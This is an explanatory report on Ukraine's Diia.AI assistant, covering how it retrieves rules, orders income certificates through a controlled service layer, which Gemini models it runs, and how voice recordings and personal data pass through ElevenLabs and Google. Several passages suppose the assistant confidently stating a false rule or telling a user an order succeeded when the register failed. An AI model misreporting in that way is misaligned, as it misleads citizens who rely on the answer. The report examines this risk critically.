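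The assistant then has to recognise that she wants compensation rather than emergency repairs or a police report. Suppose the search scores a passage about damaged homes at 0.96 and one about destroyed homes at 0.94. The first is the right one, but the gap is so small that a single misheard word could reverse the order. If the software sends Gemini both passages, Gemini can ask whether the house is still fit to live in, but if it sends only the top one, nothing in Gemini's input shows that another set of rules exists.

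With the right passage, Gemini can write the answer Fedorov described, with the name of the scheme and instructions for submitting photographs and sending the application to the commission. The woman still has to submit the application herself, whereas the agent Fedorov described in May 2025 would have done it for her.

Now suppose she adds that the house belonged to her late mother and that the family hasn't yet registered the inheritance. The approved text may not cover this. Gemini could still produce a plausible answer, such as that any family member living there can apply, and she would have no reason to doubt it. Razomua.media noted that a mistake by a government assistant can mean a missed deadline or payment.

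Software could catch some of these errors by comparing each statement in the finished answer with the retrieved passages and holding back any that the passages don't support. An ordinary safety filter would not catch them, because a polite sentence that states a false rule contains nothing harmful or suspicious. Fedorov described the guardrail as a filter on requests. Kitsoft's account doesn't mention a check after Gemini writes the answer, though the developers may have built one.

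Kitsoft says that Diia then adds the user's own data to the answer. If someone asks about their insurance record, the dates should come from the register, not from Gemini. This makes invented personal facts less likely, so most of the risk is in general statements about rules, such as who can apply and by when.

### Which version of Gemini?

Diia.AI started on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Fedorov named the model in launch week, and Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine launches state AI on Google Gemini* (2025) repeated the name on 29 September. The ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) confirmed on 9 October that the model ran on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations that build on its models.

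After that the ministry was less specific about the model. Its *A global case study from Google* (2026) referred to "Gemini Flash" in March, and by the app launch in May the ministry called it just "Gemini". A second OECD entry, *Diia.AI* (2026), still named 2.0 Flash after an update in April, but its text follows Fedorov's article so closely that it probably just repeats the older information.

Google Cloud scheduled 2.0 Flash to retire from the platform on 1 June 2026, after which customers could no longer use it. Google's separate service for developers shut the model down on the same day, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's list of changes to that service. The ministry must therefore have switched to another model at least six weeks before it launched voice. It may have switched before the app launch on 14 May, because Google closes a model to new customers a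 month before retiring it.

The ministry has not named the replacement. Google recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite to developers, and 2.5 Flash was due to stay available until at least mid-October. The best guess for December 2026 is a Flash model from the Gemini 3 series, since the ministry had praised Flash for its speed and its Ukrainian.

A new model version can give a different answer from the same passages. It may follow instructions more closely, or refuse questions that the old one answered. Google tells customers to test their most important features before they switch, and the ministry's collection of test messages would suit this well. The ministry has not published any results from before or after the change.

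According to Apolitical, the ministry's AI centre has named cost, capacity and sovereignty as long-term concerns about relying on a model that runs outside government. In one small example, Google chose when to retire 2.0 Flash, and Ukraine had to change the model behind a national service nine months after the service launched.

### What a dislike changes

When the ministry launched voice, it wrote that it was "constantly training the artificial intelligence" and that likes, dislikes and comments would help Diia.AI learn faster. Fedorov had earlier written that the team uses this feedback to "fine-tune the assistant", and the second OECD entry repeats the phrase. razomua.media went further and reported that the model retrains on the feedback.

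Strictly speaking, fine-tuning means showing a model many examples of good answers and adjusting the numbers inside it until its own answers become more like them. It's not clear that the ministry does this with feedback. In February 2026, the ministry's *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) said that the model does not store user data or use it for further training. This is compatible with "training" on feedback if the February statement only means that Google's model doesn't learn from people's conversations, while staff in Kyiv use ratings to improve the rest of the system. "Training" would then loosely mean editing texts and instructions. This is the most likely reading, though the ministry could also occasionally fine-tune Gemini on examples that contain no personal data.

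If someone gets an old deadline, presses dislike and explains the mistake in a comment, the next person to ask will probably get the same deadline, because a member of staff first has to read the comment, confirm the rule and correct the approved text. Once the search uses the new text, the correction reaches everyone, possibly within the day. If the text was right but Gemini's answer didn't match it, staff can change the instructions sent to Gemini with every request, for example by adding one to quote deadlines word for word.

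Fine-tuning takes longer, because the developers must collect many corrected answers, train the model on them and repeat their tests. It also applies to only one version of the model, so any fine-tuning the ministry had done on 2.0 Flash would not have carried over to the replacement, whereas corrected texts work with any model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that customers could fine-tune 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite in 2026, but only as a preview, Google's term for an unfinished feature.

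Ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. People ask Diia.AI about a rule because they don't know it, so they can't easily tell when the answer is wrong. They may well like a clear, friendly answer that gives a false deadline, and may dislike a correct one telling them they don't qualify for compensation. Comments are more useful because users can explain what went wrong, but few will return to leave one weeks later, when the commission rejects their application. To find the errors users miss, staff who know the rules would have to check a random sample of answers, including the ones people liked.

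## How a request becomes an official document

When someone orders an official document through Diia.AI, Gemini identifies which document they want. Diia's own software then fetches the data from a state register and produces the document. The income certificate is the only document people can order this way on the portal. The user's login establishes whose certificate it is, and their voice almost certainly plays no part in that.

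### The income certificate, step by step

An income certificate shows how much a person earned, from which sources, and how much tax and military levy they paid on it. Diia issued these certificates long before it had an assistant. The figure in the title of the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025) covers only the first three and a half months of that year. *Довідка про доходи: онлайн чи офлайн*, a leaflet from the tax service's Kyiv regional office, describes the ordinary process: people log in to the portal, choose the service, enter the period they need, wait for a notification and download the document. Diia.AI chooses the service and enters the period for them.

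Suppose a man applying for a loan opens the portal on 20 July 2026 and says, "I need an income certificate for the last six months."

To make a request, a user has to open the portal, select Diia.AI above the search bar, log in and then write the request, according to instructions dev.ua published at the 2025 launch. The user also consents to the interaction, according to Kitsoft's technical account in Digital State UA.

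The assistant then has to match his words to a service it can start. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Diia uses MCP to describe which services are available, what information each one needs and what it returns. A simplified, invented entry for this service might read "income certificate; needs a first month and a last month; returns a sealed document or an error".

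The certificate must specify whose income it covers and for what period. The man's identity should come from the login, since Gemini does not receive his name or tax number, but the period has to come from his request. "The last six months" could mean January to June, or it could include the first weeks of July. The State Tax Service of Ukraine's *Citizens have already received 625 thousand electronic income certificates* (2025) explains that the service has accepted requests for separate months in its own app since March 2025. In the London demonstration, however, Diia.AI worked in quarters. In July, the last two full quarters match January to June. If he asked in August, the last six full months would be February to July, which no set of quarters matches.

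Once the assistant has both inputs, it asks Diia to start the service. It can't query the register itself. In *How low-code sets the foundation for the world's first government AI agent*, Thian describes a "controlled service layer" between the assistant and the registers, so Gemini can trigger only actions on a short approved list. Diia's services exchange data with ministries through Trembita, the state's data exchange system. For this certificate, the data come from the state register of individual taxpayers.

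The finished document carries the tax service's qualified electronic seal, according to *Від свідоцтва до довідки про доходи* (2025), a leaflet from the tax office in Ternopil. The seal works like a digital signature but belongs to an organisation instead of a person. Anyone who receives the certificate can check on a government website who sealed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The State Tax Service of Ukraine treats a sealed electronic certificate as equivalent to a paper one.

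Diia puts the certificate in the man's account on the portal and emails it to him. His bank gets the same kind of document as if he had filled in the form. The seal shows that the figures came from the tax service, but not that the certificate covers the period he meant.

### Does the user confirm the order?

Diia.AI probably doesn't ask users to confirm the details before it orders a document, at least for an income certificate. Kitsoft's account of the process, from request to finished document, includes no such step, and in the London demonstration the assistant ordered the certificate as soon as the user had named the quarter. The developers may have added a confirmation since then, but neither the ministry nor Kitsoft mentioned one when they presented the voice feature.

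People filling in the ordinary form check the period without thinking about it, because they enter it themselves and see it before they send the request. Someone making the request by voice doesn't get that chance to check. The assistant could ask them to confirm the period ("January to June 2026, is that right?"), which would add a few seconds.

Leaving the question out is defensible for this document because an order changes nothing in the register, and the man can order another certificate if the first one covers the wrong months. The ministry's own advice is similar. Its guide *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів*, which it introduced in *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026), places Diia.AI at the third of five levels of autonomy. Systems at that level act within set rules while a person monitors them, and they must get confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

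That requirement will matter if the ministry adds the services Borniakov has talked about. In May 2026 he told a conference that people would be able to say things like "I want to sell my car" or "register my address", dev.ua reported. Issuing an income certificate only involves reading a register, but selling a car changes one and affects a buyer. A sale made with a misheard registration number would be much harder to undo than a certificate issued for the wrong quarter.

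### How Diia knows who is asking

The portal identifies people when they log in. To file a tax declaration there, people log in with a qualified electronic signature, according to EGAP's *Tax discount now in Diia*. This is a cryptographic key that a licensed provider issues to a particular person. One version, Diia.Signature, is free in the Diia app, and people can use it to log in to online tax services and sign documents, according to the State Tax Service.

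The ministry and Kitsoft describe voice only as a way of talking to the assistant, and neither mentions using it to identify people. Identifying people by voice would be a poor idea because voices can be copied. ElevenLabs has already copied Fedorov's for his digital double, and a criminal with a recording of someone else could try the same.

The drawback is that the assistant will presumably act on requests from anyone who speaks to it while the account is open. A person collecting someone else's certificate at a tax office needs a notarised power of attorney and a copy of that person's passport, but a husband could order his wife's certificate at home by speaking to the laptop she left logged in. He could do the same by typing, but with voice, the microphone might also pick up a request from someone across the room.

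The name on the certificate comes from the login and doesn't depend on anything Gemini writes. Someone who asks for a neighbour's income certificate should therefore get only their own, however they word the request.

### Why low-code made the agent possible

Iefremov, Kitsoft's chief executive, credits low-code with turning the chatbot into an agent. Kitsoft's platform, Liquio, began as a tool for building forms, checking what people enter and connecting to other systems. Kitsoft later added a way to set the order of steps in a service. Iefremov told Thian that government teams can now build, launch or update a service in four to six weeks.

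Liquio stores every service in the same format, which makes it easier to connect an AI agent. On a portal where each service has its own code, one form might have two calendars for entering a period, another might have a list of quarters, and a third might have a rule about valid dates somewhere in the page. Developers would have to write a separate connection between the assistant and each form. With a common format, roughly one connection is enough for all of them, because the same software can read the description of any service and give the assistant a list of what to ask for.

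Iefremov's explanation is convincing within its limits, but he has a commercial interest in it. Liquio is free, and Kitsoft earns money by installing and adapting it for governments.

But the five additional services that Diia's team promised for the portal's assistant at the launch had not appeared by the time voice arrived, which suggests that low-code is not most of the work. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's summary of his DOU interview, Ovcharenko had named the harder problems as handling the load, connecting registers and, above all, security. He also said that 20 services account for 70% of all requests in Diia and that the team would start with the ten most popular, of which it has delivered one on the portal.

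### What the assistant completes and what it only explains

The ministry's advertising makes the list of services sound longer than it is. *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*, in Komersant Ukrainian, reports the ministry's example of a user who writes "I need to get a subsidy", after which the AI "handles all the bureaucratic work". The assistant could not arrange a subsidy at the time. The table shows what each version could do at launch or, for the portal, when voice was added, according to the ministry, Kitsoft and news reports.

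| Version | Produces a document or handles a transaction | Looks up the user's own records | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal (text and voice) | Income certificate | Sole proprietorship, tax group, real estate, land, pension and insurance records | More than 150 services |
| App (text) | Residence certificates for adults and children; traffic fines | The user's documents | Other certificates, social payments, opening a sole proprietorship |

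For a residence certificate, the app asks the user to pick the person it is for. Dovhaniuk reported in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application* that parents can tick one child or all of them. The certificate then appears in the chat, ready to download. Picking from a list is sensible because it removes doubt about which child "my son" means in a family with two boys. A voice version would need something similar, such as reading out the names.

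The user does more of the work with traffic fines. The assistant sends a message with the date, the amount and the details of the violation. The driver presses a button to pay and gets a receipt in the chat. According to Komersant Ukrainian, the driver can also appeal in the chat or, if the car belongs to someone else, accept responsibility. The ministry counts this as a service the agent provides, but it would be more accurate to say that the assistant delivers a notice and a payment link, and the driver pays the fine. This is appropriate, because an AI system shouldn't decide that someone was speeding and pay the fine for them.

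Koval's July 2026 column named three actions that the ministry had not listed when it launched the app version: displaying a child's birth certificate, sharing a car's registration document and donating to the armed forces. Displaying or sharing an existing document is easier than producing a new one. A misheard sum would matter in a donation, and the ministry's guide recommends that a person click to approve any financial operation.

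### Where the chain can break

The assistant may choose the wrong service. This can't do much harm on the portal yet, because users can order only one document there. The man in the example might get an explanation of income certificates instead of the certificate itself, or someone who wanted their insurance record might get an income certificate they don't need. The risk will grow faster than the list of services, because n services make n(n − 1)/2 pairs that the assistant could confuse. Ten services would make 45 pairs. Most would be easy to tell apart, except for certificates with similar names.

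A mistake in the period is more likely to go unnoticed. A person who says "last year" in January may mean the calendar year that just ended or the past twelve months. The document will look official either way, and the man may forward it to the bank without reading the dates. The bank may then send it back, or it may calculate his income from the wrong months and turn him down. If he notices the error himself, he can order a new certificate at once.

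Some errors are in the register before the user makes a request. If an employer reported the wrong salary, the certificate will repeat the wrong figure under a valid seal. The most recent months may also be missing if the employer hasn't reported them yet. Neither Gemini nor Diia has anything to check the figures against. The ordinary form has the same problem, but an assistant could make it worse by reading the total aloud as though it had verified it. The ministry's guide warns that an agent working from inaccurate data can spread an error more widely, and it recommends having a way to correct disputed records and to stop using them in the meantime.

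The register may also be offline. In December 2024, a cyberattack took down many of the Ministry of Justice's registers for weeks. The tax register is a separate system, but it could fail in the same way. An ordinary form would show an error message. A language model has to put the error into words, and it could instead tell the user that the certificate is on its way, because such conversations usually end like that. The developers can prevent this by having fixed software, rather than Gemini, announce whether an order succeeded, but they have not said whether they do.

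razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) points out that the ministry publishes figures on how many people use the assistant but none on how often it makes mistakes, and no procedure for challenging what it does. The article also describes Diia.AI as having access to personal registers, which is misleading given the layer that stands in between. Its concern is still reasonable, because a barrier that keeps Gemini out of the register doesn't stop it from passing on the wrong period.

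### Services that arrive before anyone asks

In the ministry's "agentic state", Diia would offer services without waiting for a request. Fedorov said in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025) that when people did ask, a single voice command in the app would be enough. Ovcharenko said that someone registering as an entrepreneur, for example, would hear about grants, and a student starting university would hear about international programmes.

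Oksana Ferchuk, the current minister, has promised the first proactive service by the end of 2026, according to *"Diia" will start recommending available payments, benefits and programs to Ukrainians*. Diia would use information already in state registers to tell people about payments, benefits or programmes they may qualify for. The ministry would then assess how well the service worked and how people reacted. Ferchuk did not name the service, and her team was still deciding how to present the recommendations.

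It is a little odd that she called it the first, because the ministry had already called the traffic fine notices proactive in May. The difference may be that a fine is a single event, and telling someone about it doesn't require judging what they are entitled to. Working out that a person qualifies for a benefit may mean combining facts from several registers.

The best argument for proactive services is that people can't apply for help they have never heard of. Those who most need it, such as a family that has just lost its home, are often least able to search a list of programmes. The government may already have the information that would show they qualify.

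Many governments now design services around "life events" such as the birth of a child. According to *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), Estonia spent millions of euros redesigning services for major life events, but the result still suits only typical cases. It fails, for example, a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth away from where she lives and has nowhere secure to stay. The paper argues that human designers would never build a package for so rare a case, but AI agents could put together the right combination of services for her at almost no extra cost.

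The paper presents a vision more than evidence. It takes what it calls a relatively optimistic view of the technology and mostly leaves out AI safety, ethics and regulation. It does discuss the danger of promising too much and the question of when an agent's output should count as a legitimate act of the state. The Berlin centre that published the paper has a sister centre in Kyiv, which may explain why the ministry uses the same language.

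Diia also probably doesn't need a language model for this. A database can find everyone who has a newborn child and hasn't applied for the support package, using a rule that officials can read and test. Gemini couldn't find them anyway under the current design, because it doesn't see people's personal data. Diia's own software would have to identify who qualifies, and Gemini could then explain the offer and answer questions. This division of work would be good because, if the rule turned out to be wrong, staff could correct it and work out exactly who had received a mistaken offer.

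Ferchuk herself raised the objection that too many messages would annoy people. The ministry can address this fairly easily by limiting the number of messages, showing some offers only when a person opens Diia, and letting people turn them off.

Privacy is a more serious objection. People give information to the state for particular purposes, and many would be uneasy to learn that software was searching their records for something to offer them. The ministry's guide says that an agent with access to data for one task may not use it for new purposes without the person's specific consent. Diia could ask people once whether they want recommendations and which registers it may use. But those who never see the question, or ignore it, may be the people who already miss out on benefits.

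Some offers could also be cruel. A couple whose baby has died might receive a cheerful message about the newborn package because the birth was in one register but the death wasn't yet in another. Waiting a few days and checking both registers would prevent many such cases, but would slow the service for everyone else.

The hardest problem is that once Diia reliably tells people what they qualify for, those who receive no offer may reasonably assume they qualify for nothing. A displaced person whose new address isn't in the register would then stop looking and be worse off than before. The ministry could reduce this risk by keeping the full list of services easy to find and saying plainly that recommendations are incomplete. It should also check whether a sample of people who got no offer should have had one, because counts of accepted offers leave that group out.

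Proactive offers seem worthwhile on balance if people still decide whether to apply. The case for letting an agent handle everything from start to finish is much weaker, because a mistake could go through before the person notices.

### Is it the world's first national AI agent?

On launch day, Fedorov called Diia.AI the first state-run AI agent to provide services in a live chat as well as answer questions (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*). The President of Ukraine's website also tied the claim to be first to delivering services in a chat. Zelenskyy spoke more cautiously of "one of the first AI assistants in the world", according to LDaily's *AI Assistant Launched in Diia* (2025).

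Much of the apparent confirmation comes from Ukraine itself. The second OECD entry repeats the claim, but Ukraine's national contact point added it. The world record is also less impressive than it appears. Kitsoft credits Guinness World Records, but its earlier account in Digital State UA says a "World Record Book" registered the record at a summit in Kyiv on 4 November 2025. That account is more specific and doesn't mention Guinness, so Kitsoft may have mixed up the two organisations.

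Diia.AI wasn't the first government assistant. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* notes that Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had assistants, and bases the claim in its title on Diia.AI's ability to complete services in the chat. This does separate Diia.AI from several of them. Estonia began putting Bürokratt on public bodies' websites in 2022, with plans for a voice assistant that would one day handle services, but by September 2025 it still mostly answered questions and passed people on to officials. GOV.UK Chat, a British government trial, answered questions from the text of the government's website. Uzbekistan's portal also has an assistant, but the Single Portal of Interactive Public Services' *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that its answers are only advisory.

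Abu Dhabi's TAMM is a closer rival. The platform brings together more than 1,150 government services, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum highlights growing role of AI in public administration*, and it had an AI assistant in 2024. But Abu Dhabi is only one of seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates, so TAMM doesn't belong in a comparison of national systems, whether or not its assistant completed services before Diia.AI did.

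Albania's Diella is the main difficulty for the ministry. The Albanian government launched it on e-Albania, the national services portal, in January 2025, more than seven months before Diia.AI opened. It began as a text assistant and later gained a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" responsible for public procurement. By then, it had helped issue 36,600 documents, according to official figures, and could respond to voice commands and issue documents with an electronic stamp, according to news reports.

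Diia.AI had been open for only ten days at that point. Diella would have had to issue more than 3,600 documents a day to produce them all in those ten days, so most of them almost certainly came earlier. Albania was first if "helping to issue" means that people asked Diella for a document and received it in the conversation, but Ukraine's claim holds if Diella only directed them to the right page to order it in the usual way. The reports of stamped documents suggest that people received them in the conversation, but those reports come from the same weeks as Rama's announcement and don't make clear what the assistant could do in the spring.

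Ukraine was not first with voice. Diella accepted spoken requests by September 2025, about ten months before Diia.AI did.

The word "agent" can also be misleading. In its guide, the ministry says that an AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal, chooses its tools and corrects itself along the way, while an assistant works in a chat and responds to specific requests. It describes Gemini putting a meeting in a calendar on request as an example of an assistant taking on some features of an agent. Ordering an income certificate is similar, since the user names the document and the period, and the software starts one approved service. The guide allows for agents with little autonomy and places Diia.AI above its assistant level, but a one-step task involves little planning.

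The claim therefore holds if "national AI agent" means a language-model assistant on a country's main services portal that orders an official document within the chat, and if Diella only guided people to their documents before September 2025. Estonia and others had earlier assistants that would qualify under a looser definition. The guide defines an agent more strictly, and it is debatable whether the portal's Diia.AI meets that definition.

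## Where personal data and voice recordings go

When someone speaks to Diia.AI, the recording probably goes to ElevenLabs before it reaches the gateway, the software that keeps personal data away from Gemini. The ministry built the gateway before it added voice to the assistant. With voice, personal data can also leave Diia when software transcribes the question and when it reads out the answer. When it launched voice, the ministry did not explain how it protects the data at either point.

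### What is known about each step

The table follows a spoken request step by step. "Not announced" means neither the ministry nor Kitsoft gave the information when they presented the feature.

| Data | Who handles it | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the question | Probably ElevenLabs | Not announced | Not announced |
| Transcript | Probably ElevenLabs, then Diia | Not announced | Probably as long as the chat; any copy at ElevenLabs not announced |
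| Request to the language model | Google | Google's cloud; region not announced | The model doesn't store it, according to the ministry |
| Register data | The body that runs the register, then Diia | Apart from the cloud, by the official account | Diia only passes it on, according to the ministry |
| Written answer | Gemini, then Diia, which adds personal details | Google's cloud, then Diia | As long as the chat |
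| Spoken answer | ElevenLabs | Not announced | Not announced |
| Saved chat | Diia | Not announced | At most five years, if the 2022 privacy notice still applies |

"Diia" here means both the ministry and a state enterprise also called DIIA. According to a 2025 contract form for organisations that connect to the portal, the ministry owns it and the enterprise runs it as technical administrator.

The five-year limit comes from Diia's privacy notice. *What's Wrong with Diia?*, by Baranovych, Pertsiukh and colleagues, quoted the notice in 2022. The notice let the ministry keep personal data for as long as a person had an account on the portal, but for no more than five years unless the law set another period. The ministry may have changed the notice since then, and in 2022 there were no assistant chats to keep.

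Officials have often said that Diia does not hold personal data. In Ukrinform's *Personal data of Diia gov’t e-services app users inaccessible to third parties*, Mstyslav Banik, then in charge of electronic services at the ministry, said "we don't collect user data". In glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine's Digital Ministry Denies Diia Data Leak*, the ministry used the same argument to deny a reported leak, saying that Diia works with "data in transit", which it fetches from a register and passes to the user.

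The privacy notice shows that this was always a simplification, and the assistant makes it less accurate. If someone has asked about their insurance record, the saved chat contains a copy of register data, unless Diia fetches the record again each time they open the chat. Someone who got into the account could learn about the owner's property, pension and business from old chats, without making a new request.

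The second OECD entry describes a hybrid system, part on local servers and part in the cloud, with register data isolated from the cloud part. But the ministry said in February 2026 that it had moved government data from local services to Google's cloud to protect it from missiles and cyberattacks. These statements can both be true if the OECD entry means only that register data does not reach the place where Gemini runs, not that Google's computers hold no state data.

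### What ElevenLabs keeps

ElevenLabs keeps its customers' data by default. According to its *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, it does so to improve its services, fix faults and keep its systems secure. Selected large customers can use a mode in which the company deletes most data as soon as it finishes a request. The mode covers both speech recognition and speech synthesis, so it would suit Diia.AI. For the separate speech services, the customer's software has to turn the mode on in every request. If a programmer forgot the setting in one place, ElevenLabs would keep the recordings sent from there. When a customer deletes stored data in the ordinary way, copies remain in backups for up to 30 days.

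The defaults are less private if the ministry uses ElevenLabs' voice agent product, which handles the whole conversation. ElevenLabs then keeps transcripts and recordings for two years by default, but the customer can choose any other period, from scheduling them for deletion immediately to keeping them indefinitely, according to ElevenLabs' *Retention*. The customer can also turn off recordings and keep only transcripts, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio saving*.

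Another option removes names, email addresses and similar details from the transcript and bleeps them out of the recording. ElevenLabs' *Conversation history redaction* states that this happens after the conversation ends. The stored copy is therefore safer, but the systems that took part in the conversation still had access to those details.

By default, the data goes to the United States. ElevenLabs' *Data residency* lists the EU, India and Singapore as alternatives for large customers. If a customer chooses the EU, the company stores the data there, but its affiliates and subcontractors elsewhere may still process some of it, for example to provide support or moderate content. The customer can keep the processing in the EU as well by also using zero retention and connecting through the company's programming interface.

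The ministry should want that combination, and may well have it. ElevenLabs promotes the project as a showcase, so it would have little reason to refuse. The technical obstacle is that zero retention in the voice-agent product does not work with MCP, the standard through which Diia describes its services to the assistant. The ministry could get around this by keeping MCP on Diia's side of the connection and sending ElevenLabs only speech and text.

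If Google does the speech recognition instead, the standard terms are stricter. Google Cloud uses audio only to provide the service, unless the customer joins a programme that lets Google log the audio.

The ministry could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing which company receives the audio, in which region it is stored and for how long. GovInsider reported in August 2026 that the ministry plans to put voice agents into Mriia, an app for schools. If it does, publishing these details will matter more, because many of the voices would be children's.

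### How the gateway works

The ministry says Gemini produces its answers only from anonymised information. At a conference in May 2026, Borniakov said that intermediary software encodes the personal data before sending the request to the language model, then decodes the reply so that the user sees ordinary text. He said the ministry could not have launched the product without this process. European partners had feared that Ukrainians' data would end up inside a language model and stay there, dev.ua reported.

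The ministry has not published the format, so this example is invented. Suppose a woman types, "I'm Olena Moroz, my tax number is [ten digits], how long is my insurance record?" The gateway might change this to "I'm PERSON-1, my tax number is NUMBER-1, how long is my insurance record?" Gemini can interpret the question without receiving her name or tax number. It might reply, "PERSON-1, your insurance record is RECORD-1", and Diia would replace the labels with her name and the figure from the register. Borniakov used the word "encrypts", but Gemini couldn't use a sentence scrambled by ordinary encryption, so he probably meant the placeholders in Apolitical's account.

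Strictly, this is pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. Ukraine's data protection act defines anonymisation as removing the information that identifies a person directly or indirectly. Diia keeps a key that turns PERSON-1 back into Olena Moroz, so it still holds personal data. The ministry's claim is much stronger for Google, which has no key. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data need not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the person.

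A message can identify someone even without a name or number. If a user writes that she runs the only pharmacy in a named village and lost her house there in March, anyone who knows the village can identify her. The gateway could remove the village's name, but the answer may depend on it, since some wartime payments are available only in certain places. No filter can remove this risk completely, and accepting some of it is reasonable in a service like Diia.AI. But Digital State UA's *Ukraine Just Launched the World’s First National AI Assistant for Government Services* says that no personal data is exposed to the model, which filtering cannot guarantee.

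### A tax number spoken aloud

Suppose Olena Moroz says the same sentence instead of typing it. She does not need to give her name or number because she has logged in, but people used to telephone hotlines may well start by giving them.

The gateway can't remove the user's name until speech recognition has turned the recording into text, so whoever runs the recogniser receives the user's name, tax number and voice. The ministry's assurances about Gemini and the gateway could be true without covering this step.

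Personal data is also harder to remove from a transcript than from a typed message. A Ukrainian taxpayer number has ten digits, so software can find a typed one by looking for ten digits in a row. A speech recogniser may write some of the digits as words or split them into groups where the speaker paused. If it misses a digit, both the ten-digit search and a check for valid tax numbers fail, yet the remaining nine digits still narrow the search to a handful of people. Names can be hard to detect too. *Moroz* is a common surname and also the Ukrainian word for frost, and a recogniser that gets the capital letter wrong removes one of the best clues to which is meant.

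Even a good filter misses some names and numbers. If people said a name or number in 20,000 requests and the filter caught 99% of them, Gemini would receive the other 200. The ministry has not published the filter's catch rate for typed or spoken requests.

For the ministry's assurance to cover her question, the gateway would have to detect identifiers in imperfect transcripts, and the speech recogniser would have to run on computers the ministry controls. If ElevenLabs runs it on its own servers, the ministry could honestly promise only that the company deletes the recording at once and does not train on it. That would be a decent promise, but not the same as promising that no outside company receives the data.

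### An insurance record read aloud

The answer raises a separate problem. In a typed chat, Google never receives the insurance record, because Diia adds it after Gemini finishes writing.

In voice mode, the completed answer also has to go to a speech synthesiser. The ministry says the assistant speaks "the same response" that it shows as text. If this is literally true, the synthesiser receives the record. ElevenLabs supplies the synthesis, so the record would leave Diia unless the synthesiser runs on the state's own servers.

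The privacy risk depends on what the answer contains. ElevenLabs learns almost nothing from "You have 14 years and 3 months of contributions" if the text doesn't include a name. But Kitsoft says the assistant also gives information about real estate and land plots, and an answer with the address of a flat and its owner's share identifies a household. That information is sensitive in a country at war, where soldiers' families and people from occupied areas have good reasons to hide where they live.

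The ministry could avoid the problem without giving up voice. The assistant could say, "Your record is on the screen", and show the details only as text. This would work poorly for blind users, who are among the people voice is meant to help. Alternatively, the ministry could use ElevenLabs for general answers and a simpler synthesiser, running on state servers or the user's own device, for answers that contain register data. The voice would change mid-conversation, and the second one would sound worse, but the official claim that register data stays out of the cloud would also be true for speech.

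None of this shows that anyone has misused a recording or an answer, and the ministry may have put all of these protections in place. But its public assurances are about Gemini, and people who hear that "the AI" does not store or learn from their data will naturally assume the same is true of the company that processes their voice.

### What the law requires

Ukraine's main privacy law is the 2010 Law on Personal Data Protection. It was still in force, with amendments, in July 2026, according to the publisher Yurinkom Inter's edition of the act. The act lets people find out who holds their data and why, and object to its processing. It also protects them against automated decisions with legal consequences for them.

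Parliament passed a replacement, bill 8153, at first reading in November 2024. It would bring Ukrainian law close to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Ukraine must match to join the union. A companion bill would create a separate supervisory authority. At the end of October 2026, ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026) reported that the country still had no such authority. It also cited the European Commission's 2025 finding that neither the existing law nor the state's capacity to supervise it met EU standards.

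The 2010 act generally forbids the processing of biometric data, with exceptions such as the person's unambiguous consent, but it doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether voice recordings count. Under the GDPR's definition, a recording becomes biometric data when technical processing allows or confirms the identification of the speaker. A bank that recognises customers by voice is processing biometric data, while a service that only turns speech into text normally isn't.

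Diia.AI most likely doesn't use voice recordings to identify speakers, but the recordings would still be personal data. Anyone who has a recording can later make a voiceprint from it, which would be biometric data, or use it to copy the voice. This is the best reason to delete recordings quickly, since people can't change their voice the way they can change a stolen password.

The act also limits transfers abroad. It allows them to countries that protect data adequately, and it treats members of the European Economic Area and parties to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, as meeting that standard. The United States is in neither group. If the ministry used ElevenLabs' default storage there, it would need another legal ground, such as the user's unambiguous consent or suitable guarantees from the company. It would not need one if the data were stored in the EU.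 Whether switching on voice mode counts as consent to a transfer depends on what the confirmation text tells people.

Wartime rules are more permissive about the state's own systems. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine generally kept these systems on its own territory. In March 2022 the government allowed public bodies to place state information resources in foreign clouds and data centres under martial law, so that a missile strike on a building would not also destroy the registers stored there. This allows the ministry to use Google's cloud for state data. It is much less clear that an emergency rule for protecting registers was also meant to govern how a private company may handle recordings of people's voices. The ministry would have a stronger legal basis if it relied on the data protection act.

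### The critics, the ombudsman and the ministry

Diia's handling of data drew criticism before the assistant existed. Baranovych and colleagues, a group of Ukrainian security specialists, argued in 2022 that Diia concentrated too much power in one system. They said its administrators had enormous rights without proper supervision, its servers could log what people did and when, and the ministry had published neither the source code nor an independent audit.

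Some of their document is speculative, such as the warning that the ministry could send a spying version of the app to a chosen person's phone. The ministry has also answered part of it. The Record's *Ukraine’s digital chief pushes for AI-first state amid war and cyberthreats* reports that the Diia team has since opened its code and pays outsiders who find security flaws. But the argument about concentration has become stronger, because if an assistant can look up a person's business, property, pension and insurance in one conversation, a thief who gets into the account can do the same.

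A newer dispute concerns the state enterprise that runs the portal, which is becoming a joint-stock company. Experts quoted in UNN's *"Diia" changes form of ownership* feared this could lead to privatisation and trade in the data of 23 million users. The ministry replied that the state would keep 100% of the company. That addresses the immediate concern, but a later government could change the plan, and shares are easier to sell than a state enterprise.

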